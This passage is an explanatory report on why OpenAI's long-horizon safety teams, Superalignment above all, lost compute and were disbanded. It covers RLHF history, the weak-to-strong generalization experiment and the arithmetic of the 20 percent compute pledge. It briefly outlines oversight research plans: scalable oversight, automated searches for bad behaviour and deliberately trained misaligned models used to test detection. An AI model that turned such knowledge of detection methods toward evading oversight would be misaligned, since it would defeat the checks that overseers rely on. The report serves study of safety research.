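# What happened to frontier AI labs' safety research that had no product to sell

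## What does the commercial-demand explanation predict for safety research that sells nothing?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three fund safety research. Some of it improves the products they sell today. The rest, long-horizon safety research, concerns risks from future systems, and the labs began it without expecting to use it in a current product. It includes much of the work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output).

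According to the commercial-demand explanation, safety research grows where its results make products easier to sell, because customers want a model that does what they ask and does not embarrass them. This explanation does not assume that the labs are especially virtuous, and one very good case supports it.

### The best case: RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, began as alignment research. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a computer goals that are hard to write down as a formula (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). They showed a person two short clips of a simulated agent and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a "reward model", which estimated how much a person would approve of any given behaviour, and then trained the agent to score well on that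 estimate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that about 900 judgements, less than an hour of someone's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The other demonstrations were Atari games and simple robotics tasks. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a product that used the method. OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI and credited the safety teams at both companies. DeepMind (2017), describing the same collaboration, looked forward to systems that non-experts could teach.

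The product came with language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could continue a text fluently but followed instructions poorly. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and to rank the model's own answers. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself; one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. Ouyang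 and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview, the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said that his alignment team had been split between "practical alignment", which worked on the company's most capable current models, and "scalable alignment", which worked on problems that nobody had yet. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the practical work spread across many other teams and came to involve probably more than a hundred people,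 perhaps hundreds.

The published research shows the same pattern. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving human feedback, the category that contains RLHF, made up 39 percent. One paper described building small examples of misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour feedback methods close to RLHF because these would bring benefits sooner and more reliably than speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Their count excludes unpublished research, which may be extensive.

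OpenAI published the backflip experiment in June 2017 and first put an InstructGPT model on its API, as a trial, in January 2021. For the three and a half years in between, it funded RLHF without a product that used it. Commercial demand accounts well for the growth of RLHF after that, but it does less to explain why anyone funded the work in the first place, unless OpenAI already expected to find a use for it.

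### Why research without a product is the harder test

RLHF also fits nearly every other explanation of why labs fund safety. The people behind it cared about long-term risk, the experiments worked, and the models became good enough to benefit from it. All of these possible causes predict the same outcome, so RLHF is not evidence for one over another. Research with no product is a better test, because the commercial motive is weak or missing while the other motives may still be strong.

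If demand drives funding, safety research that sells nothing should be small next to safety work that supports a product. It should also be short-lived, and where it does last, it should shift towards product work. These effects should be strongest when pressure for revenue rises, because a team with nothing to sell must then compete for staff and compute against teams that have something. OpenAI and Anthropic both face that pressure. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, pointed out that both companies, whatever their research aims, are building products that need to sell and hold market share.

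Some safety research should do worse still, because it could make a product less valuable. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT that people are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make a model worse at tasks they care about. Researchers call this loss of performance the "alignment tax". Delaney and colleagues saw the same problem in research on power-seeking, the tendency of a capable system to gather resources and influence as a means to its goals. Restraining that tendency might also limit the planning ability that customers will pay for, and the danger lies mostly in the future. They found three papers on power-seeking. A safety team that does its job well may also delay a launch. Leike described such a case to AXRP, in which alignment experts ask for one more week of tests while the company forgoes a billion dollars a week, a deliberately wild figure.

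Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed systems, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical use. A crude version of the commercial-demand explanation would predict more, since these problems affect products on sale. Strauss and colleagues still attribute the gap to commercial incentives, arguing that a company has reason not to investigate or publicise faults in what it sells. The labs may do this work in private, so papers alone are a poor measure of what a lab funds.

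### The programmes

Five programmes, or groups of programmes, had no obvious product when they began.

- **Superalignment, OpenAI, July 2023.** OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people, pledged it a fifth of the compute the company had then secured, and set its work apart from the safety of current models like ChatGPT. It grew out of the "scalable" half of Leike's old team. Its main planned output was an automated alignment researcher for internal use, which, Leike told AXRP, "doesn't have to compete in the market".
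- **AGI Readiness, OpenAI, in place by 2024.** According to Quartz, the team advised the company on how ready the world was for more advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Such advice improves no model, and it might be advice to wait.
- **Mission Alignment, OpenAI, September 2024.** Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gave its purpose as promoting the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. It had seven employees at the end, and nothing in that purpose was for sale.
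- **Interpretability, Anthropic, 2021.** The work dates from the company's first year. Delaney and colleagues judged its economic benefits indirect, since no one could say which improvements a better understanding of models would bring.
- **Long-horizon alignment groups, Google DeepMind.** DeepMind had a safety team by June 2017, when it and OpenAI said they would go on working together on long-term safety. DeepMind then had no general-purpose model on the market that such work could improve.

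Only Anthropic's interpretability work and Google DeepMind's alignment groups predate the chatbot boom. The three OpenAI teams all started after ChatGPT, when the company already had a large product to defend. That they were short-lived therefore cannot show what OpenAI would have done without such a product.

### A closed team and a stopped line of research

Such a programme can have one of four outcomes. It is *dissolved* if the team and its work both end, and *absorbed* if the team ends but its work moves to other teams. It is *redirected* if the team stays but its aims change, and *sustained* if the team and its aims both continue.

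News reports usually establish only whether a team still exists. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and would fold it into broader research efforts. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that AGI Readiness was closing and its staff were moving to other teams, while Quartz added that the team's economic research group would go to OpenAI's chief economist. Platformer reported that the seven members of Mission Alignment had also moved elsewhere in the company. All three teams appear to have been absorbed, but researchers who change teams may also change subjects, and a company closing an unpopular team has an incentive to say that the work will continue.

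Counting team closures can also mislead in the other direction, by showing a loss where the work has grown. The practical half of Leike's alignment team ceased to exist as a team too, but this was because the work had outgrown it. Many more people were doing that work afterwards than before.

So research counts as "absorbed" only if evidence from after the closure shows that people still at the company are working on the same question, with the compute to do it and preferably with results. If the only evidence is a statement that staff have new managers, the fate of the research is unknown.

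Four measures help distinguish the outcomes. Staff means how many people work on the problem and where they go when they leave. Compute means what the team is allowed to use, which can differ greatly from what the company promised. Leadership means who runs the programme and how close that person is to the top of the company. Mandate means the team's stated aim, compared over time with the work it does. Labs seldom publish head counts or compute budgets by team, so assessments will often have to rely on leadership and mandate more than they should.

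### What the rival explanations predict

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of leaders and staff out of their analysis as a rival explanation. They noted that all three labs began with reducing large-scale AI risk as an important motive, so these values might produce more safety research than the incentives would. But they could not say which kinds of research the values would favour, and they thought that profit might matter more as the stakes grew. Interpretability was a difficult case because Anthropic had written most of the papers, and they acknowledged that the reason might be Anthropic's own values and history rather than incentives common to AI companies.

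| Explanation | A programme should last or grow when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | its results improve a product, cut its cost or help to release it | long survival with no product use, under rising revenue pressure |
| Founders' beliefs | people who believe in it hold power in the company | it outlasts its patrons, or ends while they are still in charge |
| Governance | a board, charter or ownership structure protects it | a change of control makes no difference to it |
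| Scientific results | its experiments succeed | a productive team closes, or a stuck one keeps its budget |
| Growing model capability | the risks it studies begin to appear in real models | its funding falls as those risks appear |

Some of these explanations are hard to separate in practice. Beliefs and governance tend to change together, because founders often choose the board and a board dispute can remove a founder. Capability is even harder to distinguish from demand. If a team that once studied imaginary future systems starts testing the company's newest model, it may be shifting towards products to save itself, or the kind of system it studies may now exist. Leike wanted Superalignment's methods to be useful for aligning GPT-5, as a check that the research was on the right track, and he did not think this made the team a product team. The kind of tests a team runs is better evidence.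 Tests for faults that customers complain about point to demand, while tests for deception that no customer would see point to capability, at least until a regulator or a large client asks for them.

### What would count against it

The main danger in the test is that the commercial-demand explanation can be stretched to fit anything, even Superalignment, which seems to have had nothing to sell. In March 2023, months before the team existed, Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that aligning superhuman AI would be enormously valuable commercially, because the public and governments would not let a company deploy such a system until nearly everyone agreed it was safe. He thought the research would pay if alignment were a big barrier in even half of all possible futures. OpenAI later listed him among the contributors to the Superalignment announcement. If he is right, even the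 purest long-horizon research is work on a future product.

The explanation covers even more cases if it includes indirect payoffs, meaning business benefits that do not come through the product. Delaney and colleagues suggested that impressive interpretability work helps a lab to hire. It could also prepare a lab for rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, they suggested, or bring burdensome rules forward by showing that such explanations are possible. These points are sensible, but together they give a lab commercial reasons both to fund interpretability and to hold back, so the explanation fits whatever the lab does.

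The remedy is to define the terms before looking at the cases. Commercial demand should mean product value, which is a direct contribution to a product's quality, cost or release. An indirect payoff falls under a different, weaker claim that safety research is good for business in general. Even that claim needs evidence that managers expected the benefit at the time of the decision and acted on it, because a benefit that someone thinks of years later cannot explain the decision.

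Aschenbrenner's version is still worth considering if it makes its own testable prediction. If labs fund alignment as an investment in future products, they should spend more on it as those products get closer. If a lab cuts alignment work while its models are improving quickly, that is evidence against his version, though it fits the narrower explanation well.

With the terms fixed, three kinds of finding would count against the commercial-demand explanation:

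- A programme keeps or gains staff and compute for several years while revenue pressure rises, with no product use and no turn towards products.
- A lab closes a safety team whose work goes straight into product launches, and keeps one whose work does not.
- Two labs under similar commercial pressure treat the same line of research in opposite ways, and the difference follows who controls each company.

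A single case of any of these would be weak evidence against the commercial-demand explanation, since companies misjudge their own interests and sometimes keep a team out of habit, but several cases at more than one lab would be hard to dismiss. The strongest support for the explanation would be closures that came when products and research were competing for the same compute, and surviving teams that turned towards products before the models provided a scientific reason to.

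## Why did OpenAI's Superalignment team last less than a year?

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and closed it in mid-May 2024, with more than three of its four planned years left. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was also its chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Leike said in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that most of his earlier alignment team came with him. Others joined from elsewhere in the company.

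### The plan

The team started from a weakness in RLHF. The method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to when the system is much smarter than they are. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer could reliably tell whether it was safe to run.

OpenAI proposed to hand much of the problem to AI. The team would build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it align stronger and stronger systems. Before that, the team had to find out whether the automated researcher could be trusted. The team would train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist people in judging work too hard for them to judge alone (scalable oversight). They would also study how far good behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they cannot (generalization).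 They would then use automated tools to search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internals. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

OpenAI also planned to share the results widely, and it considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of the work. This suggests that the research was not intended to give its products a competitive advantage.

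### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the team published its first large test of generalization. The experiment still shows what kind of work the team did and how far it had got, though frontier models have long since overtaken GPT-4, the strongest model it used.

Nobody could study people supervising a superhuman model, because no such model existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in. A small model took the place of the human supervisor and a large model took the place of the superhuman system. They worked in three steps:

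1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the "student", on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. They called this score the ceiling.

If the student merely copied its supervisor, it would score no better than the supervisor did. If it worked out what the supervisor was trying to teach, it might come close to the ceiling. Burns and colleagues measured where it landed with a fraction they called the performance gap recovered:

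performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right and the ceiling is 90 percent, so the gap is 30 points. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap, while one that scores 63 percent has recovered a tenth.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task: answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer (reward modelling).

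| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on the weak labels | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | a reward for confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | supervising in several small steps, through models of intermediate size |
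| ChatGPT reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | extra training without labels |

The student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them, which was not an obvious result. Burns and colleagues suggested that a large model has already learned a good deal about the task from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to draw this out.

The student can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the accuracy gap. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. The confidence method counters this by rewarding the student for giving confident answers of its own, even when they contradict the label. In the invented example, recovering 80 percent of the accuracy gap would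 raise the student's accuracy to 84 percent. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and no method worked on every task.

Reward modelling was the task closest to OpenAI's product, since ChatGPT's training relied on it, but it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that basic RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They saw a possible near-term use for their work, since being able to align GPT-4 with weak supervision would make aligning current models more convenient. However, they called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

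They also pointed out two ways the stand-in might be too easy. A future model will probably know human behaviour very well, so it may find human errors easier to copy than GPT-4 found a smaller model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text in which people performed these same tasks at a human level, whereas a superhuman model may have no such examples to learn from, and its knowledge may be harder to draw out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, gave further reasons for caution. It derived limits on the student's errors and traced them mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective.

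This research result was partial but encouraging, and it came only five months after the team began. A lack of results is therefore not a convincing explanation for why OpenAI closed the team five months later.

### Requests for compute

The plan depended on training and testing large models, so the team needed a great deal of compute. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never came close to receiving the pledged 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its compute came through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

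Researchers could also ask for extra processors between budget rounds. According to these sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He stayed an employee until May but never came back to work. Some reports said he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after November. They also described him as the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute.

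Five sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis, while one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if an early shortage got worse after the crisis.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs and others their shares, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. The sources may well have sympathised with the team. None of them gave a figure for the compute it received. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

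### The week of the closure

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and criticized the company publicly. That Friday, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, he said he was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get several problems right, including societal impact and confidentiality.

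OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and would reassign them within the company. Altman did not dispute what Leike had written, and first replied "he's right we have a lot more to do", as quoted by The Blaze. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement. As Kahn summarised it, they wanted to put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical ways to make later models safe. They wrote of a "very tight feedback loop" and of "harmony of safety and capabilities".

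Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them isolated. There was a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model may have more influence on it. But the team had already run its weak-to-strong experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable public model, using the company's own ChatGPT data. If OpenAI wanted more experiments on real models, giving the team more compute would have produced them.

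### What was 20 percent of OpenAI's compute?

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Leike welcomed the pledge in July 2023, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The actual amount depends on what OpenAI meant, and one of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team what it meant.

Read literally, the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute. If C is all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the pledge was 0.2C, or 0.05C a year if spread evenly over four years. Because OpenAI's total compute was growing, 0.05C would be a smaller share of it each year. The table assumes that the company used C in the first year and three times as much in each year after that. The tripling is illustrative and does not come from OpenAI. The last column shows the more generous promise that many people believed they had heard, a fifth of all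 compute every year.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute (assumed) | Fixed pledge, spread evenly | Fixed pledge as a share of the total | 20% of every year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.05C | 5% | 0.2C |
| 2 | 3C | 0.05C | 1.7% | 0.6C |
| 3 | 9C | 0.05C | 0.6% | 1.8C |
| 4 | 27C | 0.05C | 0.2% | 5.4C |
| All four | 40C | 0.2C | 0.5% | 8C |

At this growth rate, the generous reading implies 40 times as much compute as the literal one. If OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year, the four-year total would be 15C, and a fifth of that is 3C, or 15 times the amount under the literal reading.

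On an intermediate reading, "compute secured" could refer to a stock of chips rather than an amount of processor time. A fifth of the 2023 chips would then supply 0.2C a year, or 0.8C over four years, which is 2 percent of the assumed total.

The pledge was easy to misunderstand. The South China Morning Post reported it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". Without them, the pledge sounds as though it would grow with the company.

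The promise was also vague about timing. Kahn's source said the team could not rule out getting 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On a schedule like that, OpenAI might have owed less than 0.01C by the time the team closed after ten months. On an even schedule, it would have owed a little over 0.04C. So the sources' statement that the team never got close to 20 percent does not prove that OpenAI had broken the literal promise by May 2024. The repeated refusals are better evidence that OpenAI did not treat the work as a priority, because a company that intended to deliver most of the compute later could have told the team so.

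It was also unclear who should receive the compute. At the top of its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated the 20 percent "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its chief research bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could spend some of the compute outside the new team, but only on aligning superintelligent systems.

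In July 2024 five senators asked Altman, in a U.S. Senate (2024) letter, whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was spending if not. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman then wrote on X that the figure applied to safety efforts "across the entire company".

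This is the closest OpenAI has come to responding on the compute dispute, and it widened the pledge considerably. The 2023 announcement had kept the safety of current models separate, but under the 2024 wording, tests of ChatGPT before a launch could count towards the 20 percent. NDTV's account of the reply gives no figure for what any team had received. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it is keeping its word, and outsiders cannot check.

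### Evidence from the 2026 trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission went to trial in spring 2026, and several insiders testified. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports Leike's account of the company's direction, though she worked on a different team. According to the same report, she placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024. That date cannot be right, because several outlets reported the closure in May.

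Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported, and that he had compiled a document on Altman's alleged dishonesty at the board's request. If that is accurate, the team's main protector was already considering the chief executive's removal when OpenAI founded Superalignment, whether or not Altman knew it. Sutskever also told the court that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

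In the reported testimony, neither witness gave a figure for the team's compute. The verdict does not help settle the dispute either. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

### Weighing the causes

Leike blamed product priorities, and other insiders agree with him, including Campbell and Kahn's sources and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August, as the company turned towards products. These witnesses all come from the safety side of the company, so they are not a balanced sample. Still, they had worked in different groups, and OpenAI's leaders never published figures contradicting them.

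Product priorities do not explain everything. ChatGPT was already a success in July 2023, so OpenAI was under pressure to sell when it made its pledge. The company may never have meant to give the team much compute. Read literally, the pledge committed only about half a percent of four years' compute under the assumptions above, and it helped OpenAI recruit because the announcement was also a job advertisement. Or OpenAI may have been sincere in July and changed its mind as demand for chips grew. Kahn's sources did not say where the compute went instead. It may have gone to ChatGPT or to training the next model, and only the first would be a direct case of a current product crowding out research.

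The board crisis probably made matters worse. It best explains the decline that five sources described, because a team that had to bargain for compute every quarter lost its only strong bargainer. If the sixth source is right, though, the crisis cannot have started the shortage. OpenAI's board structure and the reasons the board lost also matter for other programmes, so they belong in the comparison of governance across the labs.

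The departure of both leaders explains when OpenAI closed the team better than it explains why. Sutskever had done no work for the team for about six months. Leike said he left partly because OpenAI wasn't giving the team enough compute, so his resignation was as much a result of the team's decline as a cause of it. About 25 researchers remained, and OpenAI could have appointed someone else to lead them if it had wanted to keep the team.

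The pledge's vague terms made it easy to refuse the team compute, though they were not a reason to refuse it. If OpenAI had promised a set amount each quarter, every shortfall would have visibly broken the pledge, and Leike could have pointed to it in budget meetings. Without a set amount, managers could turn down each request without ever deciding to abandon the pledge.

Most likely, Superalignment was a low priority for compute early on, lost Sutskever's protection in November, and closed when Leike quit. The commercial-demand explanation predicts this fairly well, because a team with nothing to sell lost out when compute was scarce. The explanation from founders' beliefs predicts it too, because Sutskever, the founder who cared most about the team, had lost his power. The team's loss of compute and Sutskever's loss of power happened within the same ten months, and no evidence from inside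 OpenAI shows what would have happened to the team if he had stayed.

The team's closure is harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's argument that labs will invest in alignment as powerful products come closer. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days after the closure, OpenAI announced that it was training its next frontier model and had formed a new Safety and Security Committee. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's existing processes and safeguards. The review gave some attention to safety, but it could not replace a four-year research programme on systems that did not yet exist.

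## Why did OpenAI close its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams?

After Superalignment, OpenAI closed two more teams that had no product to sell, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. Both worked on policy research, advice and communication, which take very little compute, so the competition for compute that weakened Superalignment cannot explain much about these closures.

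### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team. He had joined OpenAI more than six years earlier as a policy researcher and later became head of policy research, then senior adviser for AGI readiness. He divided readiness into two questions. The first was whether OpenAI could responsibly handle the systems it was building, and he advised the executives and the board on that. The second was whether the rest of the world could manage such systems, including by regulating OpenAI. The team was also developing a scale of AI levels, because Brundage thought the term "AGI" suggested a single threshold when there would be many steps.

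Brundage's earlier work was closer to the product, in areas that help a company release a model. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credited his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also drove the first several system cards, which OpenAI publishes with a model to describe its risks and tests.

Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that his job then narrowed from safety testing and current policy questions to only a possible superhuman AGI. Some of the near-term policy research went to newer senior staff with political backgrounds, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane. By October 2024 the team had lost much of its connection to launches.

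### Brundage's account

Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and gave three reasons. First, he had no time for some research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on publishing made some of it hard to do there. The company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write on every subject that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy, but for him they had "become too much". Second, he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, since people rightly doubt policy ideas from a company with money at stake. Third, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He did not say which reason mattered most.

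He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He called it a separate question whether OpenAI and the world were on course to be ready in time.

The post is friendly to OpenAI. Brundage encouraged people to work there and said the company had offered his next project money, API credits and early access to models, and would have no right to review what he published. He had not yet decided whether to accept. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

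Others suspected that Brundage left over a grievance. Meyer suggested that losing his economists to a new boss may have finally prompted Brundage to leave. A freelance journalist's post in The Obsolete Newsletter linked the timing to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and quoted a reader who inferred that the executives had stopped listening. These are guesses, and Brundage did not answer Meyer's questions. He thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on a draft, but he might have been being tactful or might have had little to complain about.

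His reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI closed the team instead of finding it another leader. In its statement to Fortune, the company praised his plans for independent research and gave no reason for the closure.

When the AGI Readiness team broke up, its economists moved together to a new manager. Brundage arranged for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, which was then a month old. The remaining staff joined other teams, which he did not name. One researcher who had worked closely with him soon left, telling colleagues that there seemed to be no place inside the company to continue that kind of policy work.

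### The economists who stayed

The Economic Research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, had been part of AGI Readiness until shortly before the closure. Its new manager was Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, who had held the same title at the US Commerce Department. The group can be counted as absorbed because it still existed eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a page for a talk in April, introduced one of its labour economists, who studies AI's effect on jobs.

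Accounts differ on whether the group was still free to publish its findings. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist in the group, had left that September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one colleague had left too. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become wary of publishing research on harms such as job losses and preferred to publish positive findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* added that Chatterji reported to Lehane, by then head of global affairs and a specialist in political damage control. Under Chatterji, the group had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes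 a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he added that because it was also the leading company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

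These positions are compatible. Friedlander was talking about how much research the group did, while Cunningham was objecting to limits on what it could say, and a group can grow while its employer becomes more careful about bad news. In his message, Kwon came close to accepting that a company will treat its findings differently than a university would. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identified a study that OpenAI had blocked, and without one it is hard to tell suppression from ordinary corporate caution. Cunningham did not object to all research on the product, and he lists himself as a co-author, with Chatterji and others, of *How People use ChatGPT* (2025).

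The economists were probably the most commercially useful part of AGI Readiness in its last months, because a company that sells ChatGPT benefits from research on how people use it or how much time AI saves them. They are the only part of the team known to have survived. If Cunningham was right, OpenAI also redirected their work towards its own interests.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

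Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned the same day, while OpenAI was trying to raise billions of dollars (Brice, 2024, *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*). The team explained OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public. According to Data Phoenix, it was also supposed to ensure that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, led the team.

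The Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months, and Platformer first reported its closure in February 2026. OpenAI attributed the transfer of the team's seven employees to routine reorganisation, Data Phoenix reported. A spokesperson described the team as a support function whose work was now done across the whole company, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*.

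AI companies often defend closures this way. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) described the same argument at Google and Meta, and critics' reply that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for explaining the mission to new staff, since any manager can do that. It is weaker for checking whether the company lives up to the mission, because people spread across other teams would be checking the managers they report to. No public account shows whether any of the seven still do that work.

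Achiam stayed, with the new title of chief futurist. When he testified in the Musk trial that spring, he said his job was to try to think through AI's side effects on society, the economy and national security. He called it "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. The job was close to the second half of Brundage's old question, whether the world was ready.

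In early July 2026, less than five months after taking the title, Achiam said that he would leave on the 24th. He gave no particular reason except that the time felt right, and said that people could also serve the mission from outside a frontier lab. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a Chinese news article on his departure, reported that OpenAI had not named a successor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) later listed him among several people who had left safety and ethics posts at the company that year.

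### A similar job under a new name

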